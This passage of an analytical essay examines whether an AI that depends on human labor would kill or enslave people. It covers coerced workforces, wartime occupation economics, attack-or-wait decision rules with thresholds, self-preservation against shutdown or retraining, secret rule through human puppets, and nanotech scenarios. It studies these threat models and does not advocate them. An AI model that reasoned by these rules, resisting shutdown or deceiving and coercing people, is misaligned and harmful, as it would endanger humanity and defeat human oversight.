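Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence to look for over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later if general-purpose robotics made no progress, or if robots weren't taking over more of the production chain. She also wants to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, since that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or profit. Lee would change his mind if humanoids quickly became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair, even if their hands stayed mediocre, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

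Humanoid production has been growing about as fast as Lee's test could require, but this is little evidence so far about whether the robots can replace workers, because most of them go to research and marketing. The head count that Cotra wants would be more direct evidence if someone repeated it over time. An AI that needed only a few thousand people would have more options than one that depended on tens of millions.

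## Killing most people and forcing the rest to work

An AI might avoid destroying itself by keeping alive the people whose work it needs and forcing them to do the jobs that machines can't do yet. If this worked, the AI could kill most of humanity without stopping the production chain.

An AI may not need to kill people. Turchin noted in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that it could rule by enslaving them instead. It could also pay people to help it or trick them into helping, and many of them might never learn who they were working for.

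An AI that killed most people would have to make sure that the right people survived. If a random 1 percent of the world's eight billion people lived, there would be 80 million survivors, more than enough to match the tens of millions who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI systems. But a chip plant with 1,000 engineers would have about ten left, probably without the right mix of skills, and every supplier would have the same problem.

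Ruling a living population would avoid this. The AI would need obedience from governments and companies, which already tell workers where to go and what to do. Turchin expected an AI to rule through human puppets and keep its role secret, because nobody would welcome it. He thought this would be easier in one country than everywhere at once, since a secret adviser might be enough in a dictatorship, while a democracy would need a puppet who could win elections. An AI that ruled only one country would still have to trade with the others for parts and materials.

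An AI could pay people to help it before an attack, or while it ruled a working economy. But money would buy very little after most of the world's shopkeepers and farmers had died, so the AI could no longer rely on hired helpers.

### How many workers an AI would need

In her *Asterisk* conversation with Lee, Cotra said that anyone thinking through takeover scenarios needs to know whether AI systems depend on a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she thinks "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a much more important possibility.

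Unlike robots, a coerced workforce needs food, clean water and medicine. Suppose 30 million people work in the production chain, a third of all workers feed and care for everybody, and half the population works. The AI would then have to keep 90 million people alive, or about 1 percent of humanity. If the 30 million already included the farmers and doctors, the total would be 60 million. The larger figure is close to Stross's lower estimate of 100 million people for a technological civilization, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

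Lee's main objection to a workforce of thousands is that the work is spread over too many places. Covering one post day and night takes about four people each working 40 hours a week, so 1,000 people could cover only about 240 posts worldwide. Samsung alone asked for 7,087 people a day to keep its plants safe during a strike.

An AI that only wanted to keep its existing chips running could manage with far fewer workers. A hydroelectric dam and a data center beside it might need a few hundred, and a store of spare chips could last for decades. The number that worries Cotra may already be enough for an AI relying on salvaged hardware, although it is much too small for one that has to make new chips. Even a few hundred workers would need a food supply, and somebody would have to train their successors.

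### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Cotra's thousand unskilled workers would wear cameras on their heads. The AI would watch the video, work out what was wrong with a machine and tell the worker through an earpiece which part to remove. The worker would supply the hands and the sense of touch that robots still lack. This would help a great deal after mass death, because the AI could replace a dead pump engineer with almost anyone able to use a wrench.

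However, an AI can explain only what it knows. If the last person who understood a machine's quirks had died, the AI and its worker would have to rediscover them by trial and error. A camera also can't show how tight a fitting feels, so the worker would have to describe it or learn to judge it.

Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hoped the people would refuse to put up with it. He also thought the AI would need tens of millions of them. If a thousand workers were enough, he argued, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them.

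A rough calculation supports him. A thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year supply two million hours of labor. A robot that worked nonstop for one week and then broke permanently would supply 168 hours, so about 12,000 such robots a year could replace them. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

This assumes that the robots can do the people's work, but Cotra was imagining millions of robots with thousands of people doing the remaining tasks, as in a highly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. If no robot could do those tasks, a large supply of short-lived robots wouldn't replace the people. Lee still doubted that thousands of people would be enough.

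Some people already wear cameras at work to train robots. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while doing household tasks. Robot companies buy this footage because robots can't learn hand movements from what is already on the internet. A workforce directed by earpiece would produce similar recordings on every shift, which could help the AI replace the workers with robots.

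### AI agents that hire people

AI agents, which are systems that use software on their own to carry out tasks, have been able to hire people for physical work since early 2026. On the website RentAHuman, a customer or an agent posts a task, sets a budget and specifies what proof it wants, such as a photograph. People nearby apply. The site holds the payment until the customer or agent reviews the proof and approves the work. It claims to have more than 787,000 profiles, which together list over 100 countries.

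The early jobs were mostly errands and stunts. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver more beer when supplies ran low. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick, but one that pointed to a real limitation of AI. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing.

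The most careful count suggests that agents were still a small share of the customers. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on May 31, 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing promotions and other posts that were not tasks left 779. Nearly half of these required physical action. Only 72 labeled the customer as an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. More than half of the 779 had already been canceled. The sample was not random, and the labels can't show who was really behind a task.

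The company's live projects now include a laundromat managed by AI, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. The company, which has a team of three, is using the laundromat to learn how AI agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. A power plant would be harder to staff this way, because a stranger can't simply accept a task and walk in.

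An AI can use these services to get an errand done without a body or a threat, but that doesn't show it could assemble a skilled industrial workforce. The services also rely on ordinary payment systems and telephone networks. An AI could use the services to prepare a small site while the economy was still working.

### What Germany extracted from occupied France

Military occupations provide better evidence on whether force can keep an industrial economy working. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations during the two world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that ruthless occupiers can exploit industrial societies by repressing opponents and compelling the rest to collaborate. Many scholars had assumed that modern nationalism would make such conquests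 unprofitable.

He thought modern economies could be easier to exploit than older ones. Most people in them don't grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Computers and cameras also help the authorities watch people. Both points would apply to an AI that controlled the food supply and could follow millions of video feeds at once.

France under German occupation is among the best-documented cases. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares France's payments with its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produced in a year.

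| Year | Payments to Germany, billions of francs | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Germany initially charged France 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion a year, which is close to the payment for 1941. The shares for 1940 and 1944 look low partly because the occupation covered only part of each year. The payments in the table add up to about 862 billion francs. After adjusting for the sharp rise in prices during the war, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 479 billion, or 111 percent of France's GDP in 1939. They warn that the GDP figures are uncertain and leave out much of the black market, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower. But the payments don't include goods that the Germans seized.

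Germany also got a great deal of work out of the occupied countries. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort by 1943. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Denmark delivered only about a tenth, which Scherner and White attribute to politics. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

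Much of this happened without a guard over each worker. The Bank of France created francs and credited them to a German account, and German buyers spent them on French goods. The French government in Vichy had to fund the payments by taxing, borrowing and creating more money. French firms still had customers and French workers still received wages, though both could buy less. Occhino and colleagues estimated that the payments required cutting consumption by 16 percent for twenty years.

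The occupiers never had complete control. Scherner and White report that people in the Netherlands hid about 20 to 25 percent of the country's farm output from the official statistics, but that such clandestine production did not greatly hinder the occupiers. This suggests that a coercive ruler can tolerate a good deal of cheating. However, a chip plant would produce nothing if it lost a fifth of its process steps, whereas a farm that loses a fifth of its harvest can still feed people.

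### Objections to Liberman

The political scientist Stephen Brooks accepted that Liberman had disproved the idea that modern nations always resist effectively. But in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), he argued that Liberman's sample was biased because it included only countries that an invader had conquered and controlled well enough to exploit. Some of the reasons France fell quickly in 1940 may also have made it easy to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit if Germany had managed to invade it.

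Brooks also thought the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after the Second World War, counted against Liberman's argument. A 1988 report shocked the Soviet premier by estimating that subsidies to the Eastern European allies cost $17 billion a year. The Soviet case may be more relevant to an AI than France, because Soviet control lasted for decades. In *Vassals can be good for you*, Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, found Liberman too sure of himself and asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza.

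Brooks mainly argued that production had changed since 1945. Companies now make a car's parts in several countries, so a conqueror who captures a transmission factory doesn't also get the engine plant. The conqueror has to build the missing plants or buy the parts from people who may not want to sell. Chipmaking is even more dispersed. An AI that ruled the whole world would not have this problem, but it would have to control all the necessary countries at once.

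Skilled work is also harder to supervise. Brooks pointed out that a guard can see whether a laborer is digging but can't easily tell whether an engineer who seems idle is shirking or thinking. Closer supervision tends to reduce innovation too. An AI might supervise better than an occupying army because it would understand more of the work. But it would have the most trouble judging the workers it most needed to keep, those with tacit knowledge it lacked.

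### How a world after mass death would differ

The occupied countries still had most of their people. France kept its farms, railways, ministries and police, and could trade with Germany and other countries in the region. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) describes the payments as probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). An AI that had killed most of humanity would have no intact state to exploit.

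The French economy shrank during the occupation even though the French state remained intact. Liberman blamed such declines on shortages of raw materials, not on resistance by the population. This supports his argument that coercion works, but if an AI had killed most of the world's miners and truck drivers, its remaining workers might obey every order and still lack the materials they needed.

There is also little reason to think greater brutality would have produced more. Germany exploited the conquered Slavic countries more ruthlessly than it did France, according to The Wilson Quarterly, yet Scherner and White found that it mobilized resources more thoroughly in richer occupied countries than in poorer ones. Wealth may explain much of that difference.

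An occupier also needs people to enforce its orders. Germany had its own army and many French collaborators. An AI without capable robots would have to recruit human guards. At one guard for every 20 workers, a workforce of 30 million would need 1.5 million guards. The AI could threaten to cut off the guards' food, but it would need other people to guard the food.

The French authorities cooperated partly because they saw collaboration as a lesser evil that served the country's long-term interest. Survivors of a mass killing would find it harder to believe that cooperating served theirs, since the AI would presumably kill them too once it no longer needed them. An AI that took control without mass death could make more credible promises and offer its workers something close to their old lives.

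### Finding a few helpers or winning over every specialist

In the AI Impacts post, Heninger thought an AI would find it much harder to win over every necessary specialist than to persuade a smaller group of its own choosing. This is perhaps partly because the specialists have very different beliefs.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would willingly help an AI. If the AI needs any ten helpers, it can approach 10,000 people and expect about ten to agree. But if it needs ten particular specialists, each with the same chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is one in a million trillion trillion. Evidence that AI systems can find some willing helpers is therefore very weak evidence that they could keep a chip plant running.

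Threats would improve the AI's odds of filling each job, as would having several people who could do it. If 20 people were qualified for each job and each had an even chance of giving in, only about one job in a million would stay empty. If an attack left only one qualified person per job, about half the jobs would stay empty. Real people would influence one another, so their choices would not be independent, but killing most of the specialists would still leave the AI with fewer replacements for anyone who refused, fell ill or died.

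One commenter on Heninger's post expected instead that an AI that wanted to expand would become self-sufficient fastest, and with the fewest resources, by keeping some people alive, possibly for several human generations. The commenter also suggested that an AI might control a fraction of today's population through implants, but nobody has invented those, so they don't count as existing means.

The commenter did not estimate how difficult this would be. Keeping most people alive and ruling them would probably be easier for an AI than killing them and retraining the survivors, because today's workers already know their jobs and a working economy already feeds them. The main drawback of keeping them alive would be the risk that they found a way to switch the AI off.

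## Why an AI might attack while it still needs people

An AI that keeps people alive because it needs their work also gives them time to switch it off. On LessWrong, jimrandomh argued that this could make an early attack a reasonable gamble. The AI would only need to be confident that it could secure chip plants later. It would weigh the risk of failing at that against the risk that people would kill it or launch a different misaligned AI if it waited.

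Jimrandomh was answering someone who thought a cautious AI could avoid the gamble by earning money online, paying its own bills and hiding copies of itself on rented servers in many places. That person thought such an AI would want human society to continue. Jimrandomh replied that the AI would still be at risk, because another misaligned AI would probably take over every computer and halt its rivals.

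### A rule for attacking or waiting

Splitting the chance of success after waiting into two parts makes the earlier comparison between attacking and waiting more precise. The AI should attack now if

s > w × r

where s is the chance that an early attack succeeds and the AI then rebuilds what it needs, w is the chance that it survives the wait with its goals intact, and r is the chance that it succeeds after waiting.

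Suppose s is 0.3 and r is 0.95. If w is 0.9, waiting gives the AI a 0.855 chance of success, so it should wait. If w is only 0.25, waiting gives it a chance of about 0.24, so it should attack, even though the attack has a 0.7 chance of failing. The two options are equally good when w is about 0.32.

The value of s depends on whether the attack works and whether the AI can rebuild afterward. An s of 0.3 might be a 60 percent chance that the attack works times a 50 percent chance that the AI can then rebuild. If rebuilding were impossible, s would be zero and the AI would never attack while it depended on people, however soon it expected them to shut it down. But salvage probably gives it some chance of rebuilding, and with any chance at all, attacking becomes the better gamble once w is low enough.

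w falls as the wait gets longer. The table shows how high the yearly risk of shutdown, retraining or defeat by another AI would have to be for attacking to be the better choice, with s and r as above.

| Years until the AI could do without people | Yearly risk above which it should attack now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 2.3% |

An AI that expected to need people for another fifty years, Lee's median forecast, would therefore have a reason to attack even at a fairly low yearly risk. But if robotics were that far behind, rebuilding alone would also be harder. If s were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the fifty-year threshold would rise to 6.7 percent. Slow progress in robotics could make an early attack more or less likely, depending on which effect is larger.

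### What could go wrong for an AI that waits

A 2 percent yearly risk would be very low for a present-day AI model, since companies often replace their models within a year or two. The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that developers might also change the AI's goal through further training. The developers might not care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but for the AI this would be a catastrophe. They could also abandon the model for reasons unrelated to its behavior, such as a rival's better model or a boardroom dispute.

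An AI could accept its own replacement if its successor had the same goals. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, a forum discussion, suggests that developers could easily prevent this with modest changes to how they build each model. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers*, a post about bargaining with AIs that hide their aims, proposes deliberately varying the training data so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share goals. This would make it harder for the models to cooperate, but it would also lower w for each model, giving it less reason to wait.

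In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that an AI without good robots would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. They still think an AI facing replacement by a new version might act against people without being sure its plan would work. Developers could fake such a replacement to see whether the AI tried to escape, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this would require an isolated environment and extreme care.

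An AI may need to act urgently but have no opportunity to do so. According to *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, an AI would probably first have goals and understand its situation in the middle of training. It would then have to take over before the next training step changed it, which would be very hard for a system of modest ability. Its w and s might both be close to zero.

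People's fears could also lower w. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) borrows from research on war the idea that a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the weakening side may prefer to act while it can. As robots improved, people would be the weakening side. If an AI expected people to act early, it would have more reason to attack first, which would justify their fears.

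### Patience and the value of success

The rule ignores how much an AI cares about the distant future. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, includes this in a model of an AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs. The AI values each period's reward at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p in each period. If it attacks, it pays a one-time cost C and is then safe forever. Attacking is better for the AI if

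C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For a patient AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, the right-hand side is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. For a short-sighted AI with γ at 0.5, the right-hand side is still negative when the chance of shutdown is 50 percent, so that AI wouldn't attack even if it lost no reward by doing so.

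Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds and that waiting never improves the AI's chances. Neither is true of an AI that still needs human workers. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds with probability s, that attacking does not itself reduce the AI's payoff, and that failure gives a payoff of zero. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period, the patient AI does better by attacking than by waiting only when s is above 0.51. If that chance is 10 percent, an s of just over 0.09 is enough.

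The rule s > w × r also assumes that every success is worth the same, but an AI might not need the whole world to get most of what it wants. The comment on *Making deals with early schemers* says that people could buy off such an AI with a tiny share of future resources. If the AI valued complete control at 1 and a guaranteed small share at 0.9, it would prefer the share to either the early attack, worth 0.3, or the later one, worth 0.855. But it would have to believe the guarantee, which is a problem for any bargain between people and an AI.

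### Goals that do not require the AI to last

The fifth premise of the self-defeat argument is that the AI's goals require it to survive. A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong thread gave an example in which they don't. Someone tells an AI to minimize the global warming that people will cause, but specifies the goal badly, and the AI kills everyone to stop their emissions. It would achieve that goal even if its data center lost power the next day.

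In the AI Impacts post, Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seek control. That covers an AI that only wants to finish today's task, but not the AI in the climate example, which cares about warming centuries from now and can achieve nearly all of what it wants with a single act. Heninger assumed that an AI with long-term goals must stay around to keep pursuing them, which is true if the goal is to run a factory forever but not if it is to prevent something forever.

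Even this AI might have a reason to survive. If a few thousand people lived through the attack, their descendants could eventually start burning coal again, and the AI would have to keep running to stop them. But an attack that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would already have eliminated most of the warming the AI was told to minimize, so it might accept the rest.

Because the AI doesn't need to rebuild, its s includes only the chance that the attack works. In the earlier example, s would be 0.6 instead of 0.3. The AI might still wait if it expected to have a more reliable way to kill people later, but a shortage of robots wouldn't hold it back.

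It's hard to say how common such goals would be. Saklakov relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues. He takes it to show that, under broad conditions, the best strategy for almost any randomly chosen goal avoids shutdown. That suggests goals like the climate example are rare among all possible goals. But developers don't choose goals at random, and many ordinary instructions ask an AI to prevent something or finish a job.

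### An AI that overrates its own abilities

The rule uses the AI's own estimates, which could be badly wrong. Suppose an AI thinks s is 0.3 when it is really 0.05, and correctly puts w at 0.25 and r at 0.95. It will attack because 0.3 is more than 0.24, although waiting would have given it almost five times the chance of success. The sixth premise fails here in an unusual way, because the AI knows that it needs the production chain but is wrong about whether it can replace the workers.

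This kind of mistake seems quite likely. One forum commenter thought that existing robots were nearly good enough for an AI to begin building a factory, but that an AI that believed it could do this would probably be wrong the first time. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one possible cause of such a war. Goldstein is discussing how the two sides might misjudge each other, but an AI could also misjudge its own untested skills.

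The risk grows with the number of different AI systems. If 20 separately trained systems were able to attack, and each had a 5 percent chance of mistakenly doing so while it still needed people, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be 64 percent. Extra copies of a single model would add less risk, because they would tend to make the same judgment. One mistaken attack could kill most of humanity, so the restraint that the self-defeat argument predicts would have to work in all 20 systems.

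### People who use an AI to kill

An AI may also cause mass death because a person told it to. The economist Noah Smith came to see this as the main danger after years of skepticism about extinction from AI. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he argued that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had no plausible way to cause extinction. He considered nuclear war, biological weapons, killer robots and other ways humanity might die, and concluded that a system that could only talk added little to the danger of any of them. He wrote that terrorists could already find dangerous information with a search engine, and that if a chatbot could talk someone into releasing a weapon, a human fanatic would sooner or later do the same.

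In December 2025, Smith wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was "not very afraid" of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. Two months later, after readers asked about a gloomier post, he explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that the gloom came partly from a bad mood, but that he had also become much more worried about catastrophe. He had not foreseen that language models would write and run software on their own, and he now feared that someone could direct such a system to create and release a pandemic.

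Smith accepts much of the self-defeat argument but became more worried about AI. He still thought AI depended on people. He wrote that an AI could safely dispense with humanity only if it controlled an automated chain from mining to chips and robots, and that it would need people to act for it in the physical world "for years to come". He therefore did not consider a robot uprising an immediate danger.

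Smith explained why in an interview for Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* ("P(Doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He had expected that more powerful AI systems would start acting on their own wishes, and that people would learn of the danger from the first incidents. He now thinks AI could become very powerful while remaining obedient, more like a genie than a god. He considers an obedient AI more dangerous because some of the people giving it orders will want to do harm. He also worries that an AI will misread a harmless order as a harmful one.

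Smith raised his estimate of the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization from about 1 percent to about 10 percent. The new estimate is weak evidence, since he reached it partly by arguing with several AI models until their estimates rose from 1.5 percent to 10. His reasoning is more useful because it identifies a case in which the fifth premise doesn't apply. An obedient AI pursues its user's goal, and a user who wants everyone dead may not care whether the data centers keep running, or even whether he survives.

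Some people who might misuse AI would have a reason to wait until it no longer needs humans. Bengio and colleagues mention those who would like AI to replace humanity. Anyone with that goal would need the AI to outlast people, so the self-defeat argument should matter to them, but it would not matter to someone who only wanted to kill.

How many people could carry out such an attack depends on whom AI helps. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the typical American mass shooter is a lone man in his mid-thirties without special expertise or resources. Few people with a mass shooter's motive could use AI that mainly made experts faster, but many more could use AI that replaced most of the expertise. Even then, such an attack would probably leave survivors. Smith expects some, though he isn't sure they could rebuild civilization.

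An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to refuse such an order, because obeying could cut off its own power. Its drive to preserve itself, which researchers usually treat as a danger, might then save people. Smith also finds it reassuring that an AI might not do exactly what it is told, and compared such an AI to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

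### Which AIs the argument restrains

The self-defeat argument is strongest for an AI that is patient, judges its abilities accurately, and has goals that require it to keep working. Such an AI has good reason not to kill the people it depends on, as long as it expects to survive until robots can replace them. Developers could strengthen that expectation by keeping old models running, but this would also preserve any model that was only delaying an attack until robots could replace people.

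## Why some takeover scenarios assume new technology

An AI that did not wait for robots would need some other replacement for human workers. Several well-known takeover stories provide one by assuming machines that nobody has invented. Existing weapons could already kill most people, so the new machines are needed to do the work people did, such as running power plants.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin considers one attack that uses nanotechnology and another that doesn't. In the second, the AI uses engineered viruses, nuclear warheads and swarms of drones. The infrastructure is harder to obtain than the weapons, because the AI must first take over a country and build a robot industry there.

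### Turchin's five requirements

Molecular nanotechnology would consist of microscopic machines that arrange matter atom by atom and copy themselves. Turchin listed five things an AI's infrastructure would have to provide for the AI to kill everyone and keep running, and he thought these machines could provide all of them.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it | How molecular machines would meet it |
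|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People see the robot factories and attack them before they are finished | The machines stay hidden until the final strike |
| Speed of killing | Survivors have time to retaliate | The machines kill everyone at once |
| Independence from people | The AI still needs the grid and a few data centers, which people can bomb or switch off | The machines run without human operators and use their own energy sources |
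| Quick construction | The first powerful AI loses its head start | The AI needs a few weeks to obtain DNA and a few days for the first copying |
| A path to greater intelligence | Other AIs soon catch up | The machines compute better than chips do |

Of the reasons for assuming new technology, only the speed of killing concerns the killing itself. Independence would help the AI survive afterward. The path to greater intelligence would partly serve the same purpose, because Turchin imagines the AI moving its computation onto the new machines. Secrecy and quick construction would protect the AI while it prepares. An engineered pathogen might be secret, quick to make and fast to kill, but it couldn't keep the AI's computers running.

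Molecular machines would meet so many requirements at once because they copy themselves. The AI would need no large factory that people might notice, and no suppliers once the copying had begun. But the copying would have to be extremely fast. If the first machine had the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, producing a ton of machines would take 60 doublings. That is two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day. For comparison, Binder's estimates of a robot economy's doubling time range from four months to about two years.

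Turchin found few alternatives with all five properties. One was a world already full of robots, with one in every home, so that the AI would have little left to build. Another was biotechnology that let an AI program living things to do its work. He counted this as a kind of nanotechnology, but thought an AI could not move its computation into living tissue.

### Yudkowsky's example

The scenario that Turchin had in mind comes from Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's claim is more general than the scenario. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI with a reasonable way to affect the world would not find it hard to gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Nanotechnology is the concrete example he usually gives, and it has these steps:

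1. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order.
2. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines.
4. Those machines build "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
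5. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time.

The AI in this story needs people only once, when it uses their internet, their protein companies and one helper. After that, the bacteria get their energy from sunlight and their materials from the air. That independence from people matters more to the self-defeat argument than how the bacteria kill.

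Yudkowsky's story ends with everyone dead and doesn't explain how the AI's own computers keep running. Bacteria that can copy themselves and poison people can't necessarily run a large AI model or repair a data center. If they could only kill, the AI would be no better off than after a pandemic. So his general claim requires that the same technology, or something else the AI invents, also provide computing. He presumably thinks an AI able to design the bacteria could manage that.

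He calls the scenario a "lower-bound model" of what a very intelligent system could do, meaning that he expects a real superintelligence to do at least this well, perhaps by a method no person has thought of. The scenario is therefore hard to refute by finding a flaw in one step, but its details are also not a prediction.

### Cotra's route past robots

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without a large robot industry. In her conversation with Lee, she imagined superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produced small, self-copying, partly biological machines. Collier called these "classic nanobots", but Cotra had a range of sizes in mind.

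In Cotra's version, people do much of the early work, so the AI depends on them until the research succeeds. The research might look like ordinary biotechnology to the people in the laboratory. The AI might need many scientists for years, along with their equipment and supplies, whereas Yudkowsky's AI needs a single unwitting helper.

Lee did not rule this out. He thought enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but that it might take a different kind of technology and decades of development. Cotra found it hard to give the route a very low probability. She said they disagreed about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover radically new technology.

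This disagreement affects what counts as a warning. Cotra and Lee agreed to watch for progress in humanoid robots, but that would give very little warning of a laboratory project to replace robots with something else. An AI could therefore become self-sufficient while humanoids were still breaking down every week.

### Growing computers instead of making chips

The AI in Byrnes's salvage scenario would eventually have to replace its chips, but he suggested it might not need a semiconductor industry to do so. He argued that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computing devices. Robots could tend these devices in vats and supply them with widely available materials such as plants and oxygen.

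Byrnes had used the idea before, against an imagined opponent who accepts that an AI could run on salvaged chips but says it could do so only until the last one failed. Another forum member objected that such brains would take too long to train, and that silicon's main advantage is its speed. Byrnes thought a training time of ten years might not matter here. At the failure rates considered earlier, between 39 and 74 percent of the AI's salvaged chips would still work after ten years, so it could keep running while the first brains were trained.

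Energy would not be a large obstacle either. A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fiftieth of the power used by a data-center GPU and its share of a server. A hectare of wheat at the world's average yield contains enough energy for about 75 brains, before losses in turning grain into sugar.

The AI would still need sterile vats, a way to deliver oxygen and remove waste, and some connection between the tissue and its machines. It would also have to get its knowledge and goals into the tissue. If Turchin is right that an AI's computation can't move into living tissue, each brain would have to learn from scratch. The AI would then have to make sure the new mind shared its goals, which is much the same problem AI developers face today.

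### Less ambitious inventions

Other writers argue that an AI could replace people with technology less advanced than molecular machines. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post, proposes two substitutes in case the engineer Eric Drexler's designs prove impossible. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* is the basis for much of this discussion. The first substitute is an engineered species that builds large machines. A gram of DNA can hold about 215 petabytes of data, so the creatures could in principle inherit instructions for building a nuclear power plant or a lithography factory. The second is a robot factory that copies itself.

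One commenter replied that there is no obvious way to build GPUs with engineered biology. Another suggested that the AI could use ordinary computers to control large animals remotely, pointing out that some animals multiply within one to three days on air and simple feed. The animals would do physical work for the AI, but it would still need chips. A skeptic added that fruit flies, which multiply quickly, can't do or learn much that would be useful to an AI.

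Another participant in the discussion asked why the world would jump from no self-copying machines to machines that outgrow all of human industry. It seems more natural to first pass through a stage in which machines copy most of themselves but still need some manufactured parts. An AI that attacked during that stage would have the closure problem described earlier.

The salvage plan also relies on an invention, in this case more efficient AI software. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a human-level AI could run on one high-end gaming computer of the time. He noted that his plan for robots to build more robots "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. At a kilowatt per GPU, each robot would need ten megawatts, or more than 140,000 rooftop solar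 panels.

### What the assumption costs

A scenario that needs a new invention is less likely than one that is the same in every other way but doesn't need it. Turchin pointed out that many people consider both superintelligence and nanotechnology improbable. They find the combination more improbable still, which he thought explained much of the skepticism about AI risk. The probability of both is

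P(superintelligence) × P(nanotechnology, given superintelligence)

If someone gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance, and gives nanotechnology a 20 percent chance if superintelligence exists, the chance of both is 4 percent. But the second number should usually be higher than the chance that people would develop nanotechnology on their own, because a superintelligence would be better at inventing things. If the second number were 70 percent, the chance of both would be 14 percent, and no second number could raise it above the 20 percent for superintelligence.

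In the fast version of Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI develops nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or even hours. This version requires more than two claims to be true. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes a series of assumptions behind it, including how much room an AI would have to improve itself. Someone could find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. If a scenario needed four claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before, its overall probability would be 24 percent.

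The new technology may also take longer to develop than the scenarios allow. Byrnes's critic expected it to need at least a year of real-world experiments. AI systems learned board games quickly because they could play millions of games with clear results and no penalty for failure. Laboratory experiments give slower and less certain results, and failures use up materials. Another forum member doubted that existing scientific data contained enough information to design such machines, and expected an AI to need microscopes, vacuum chambers and many rounds of testing.

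If ordering DNA and testing the result takes three weeks, a year allows about 17 rounds. Yudkowsky's AI seems to get everything right in about one. The AI could test many designs in each round, but it could not use the results until the round ended.

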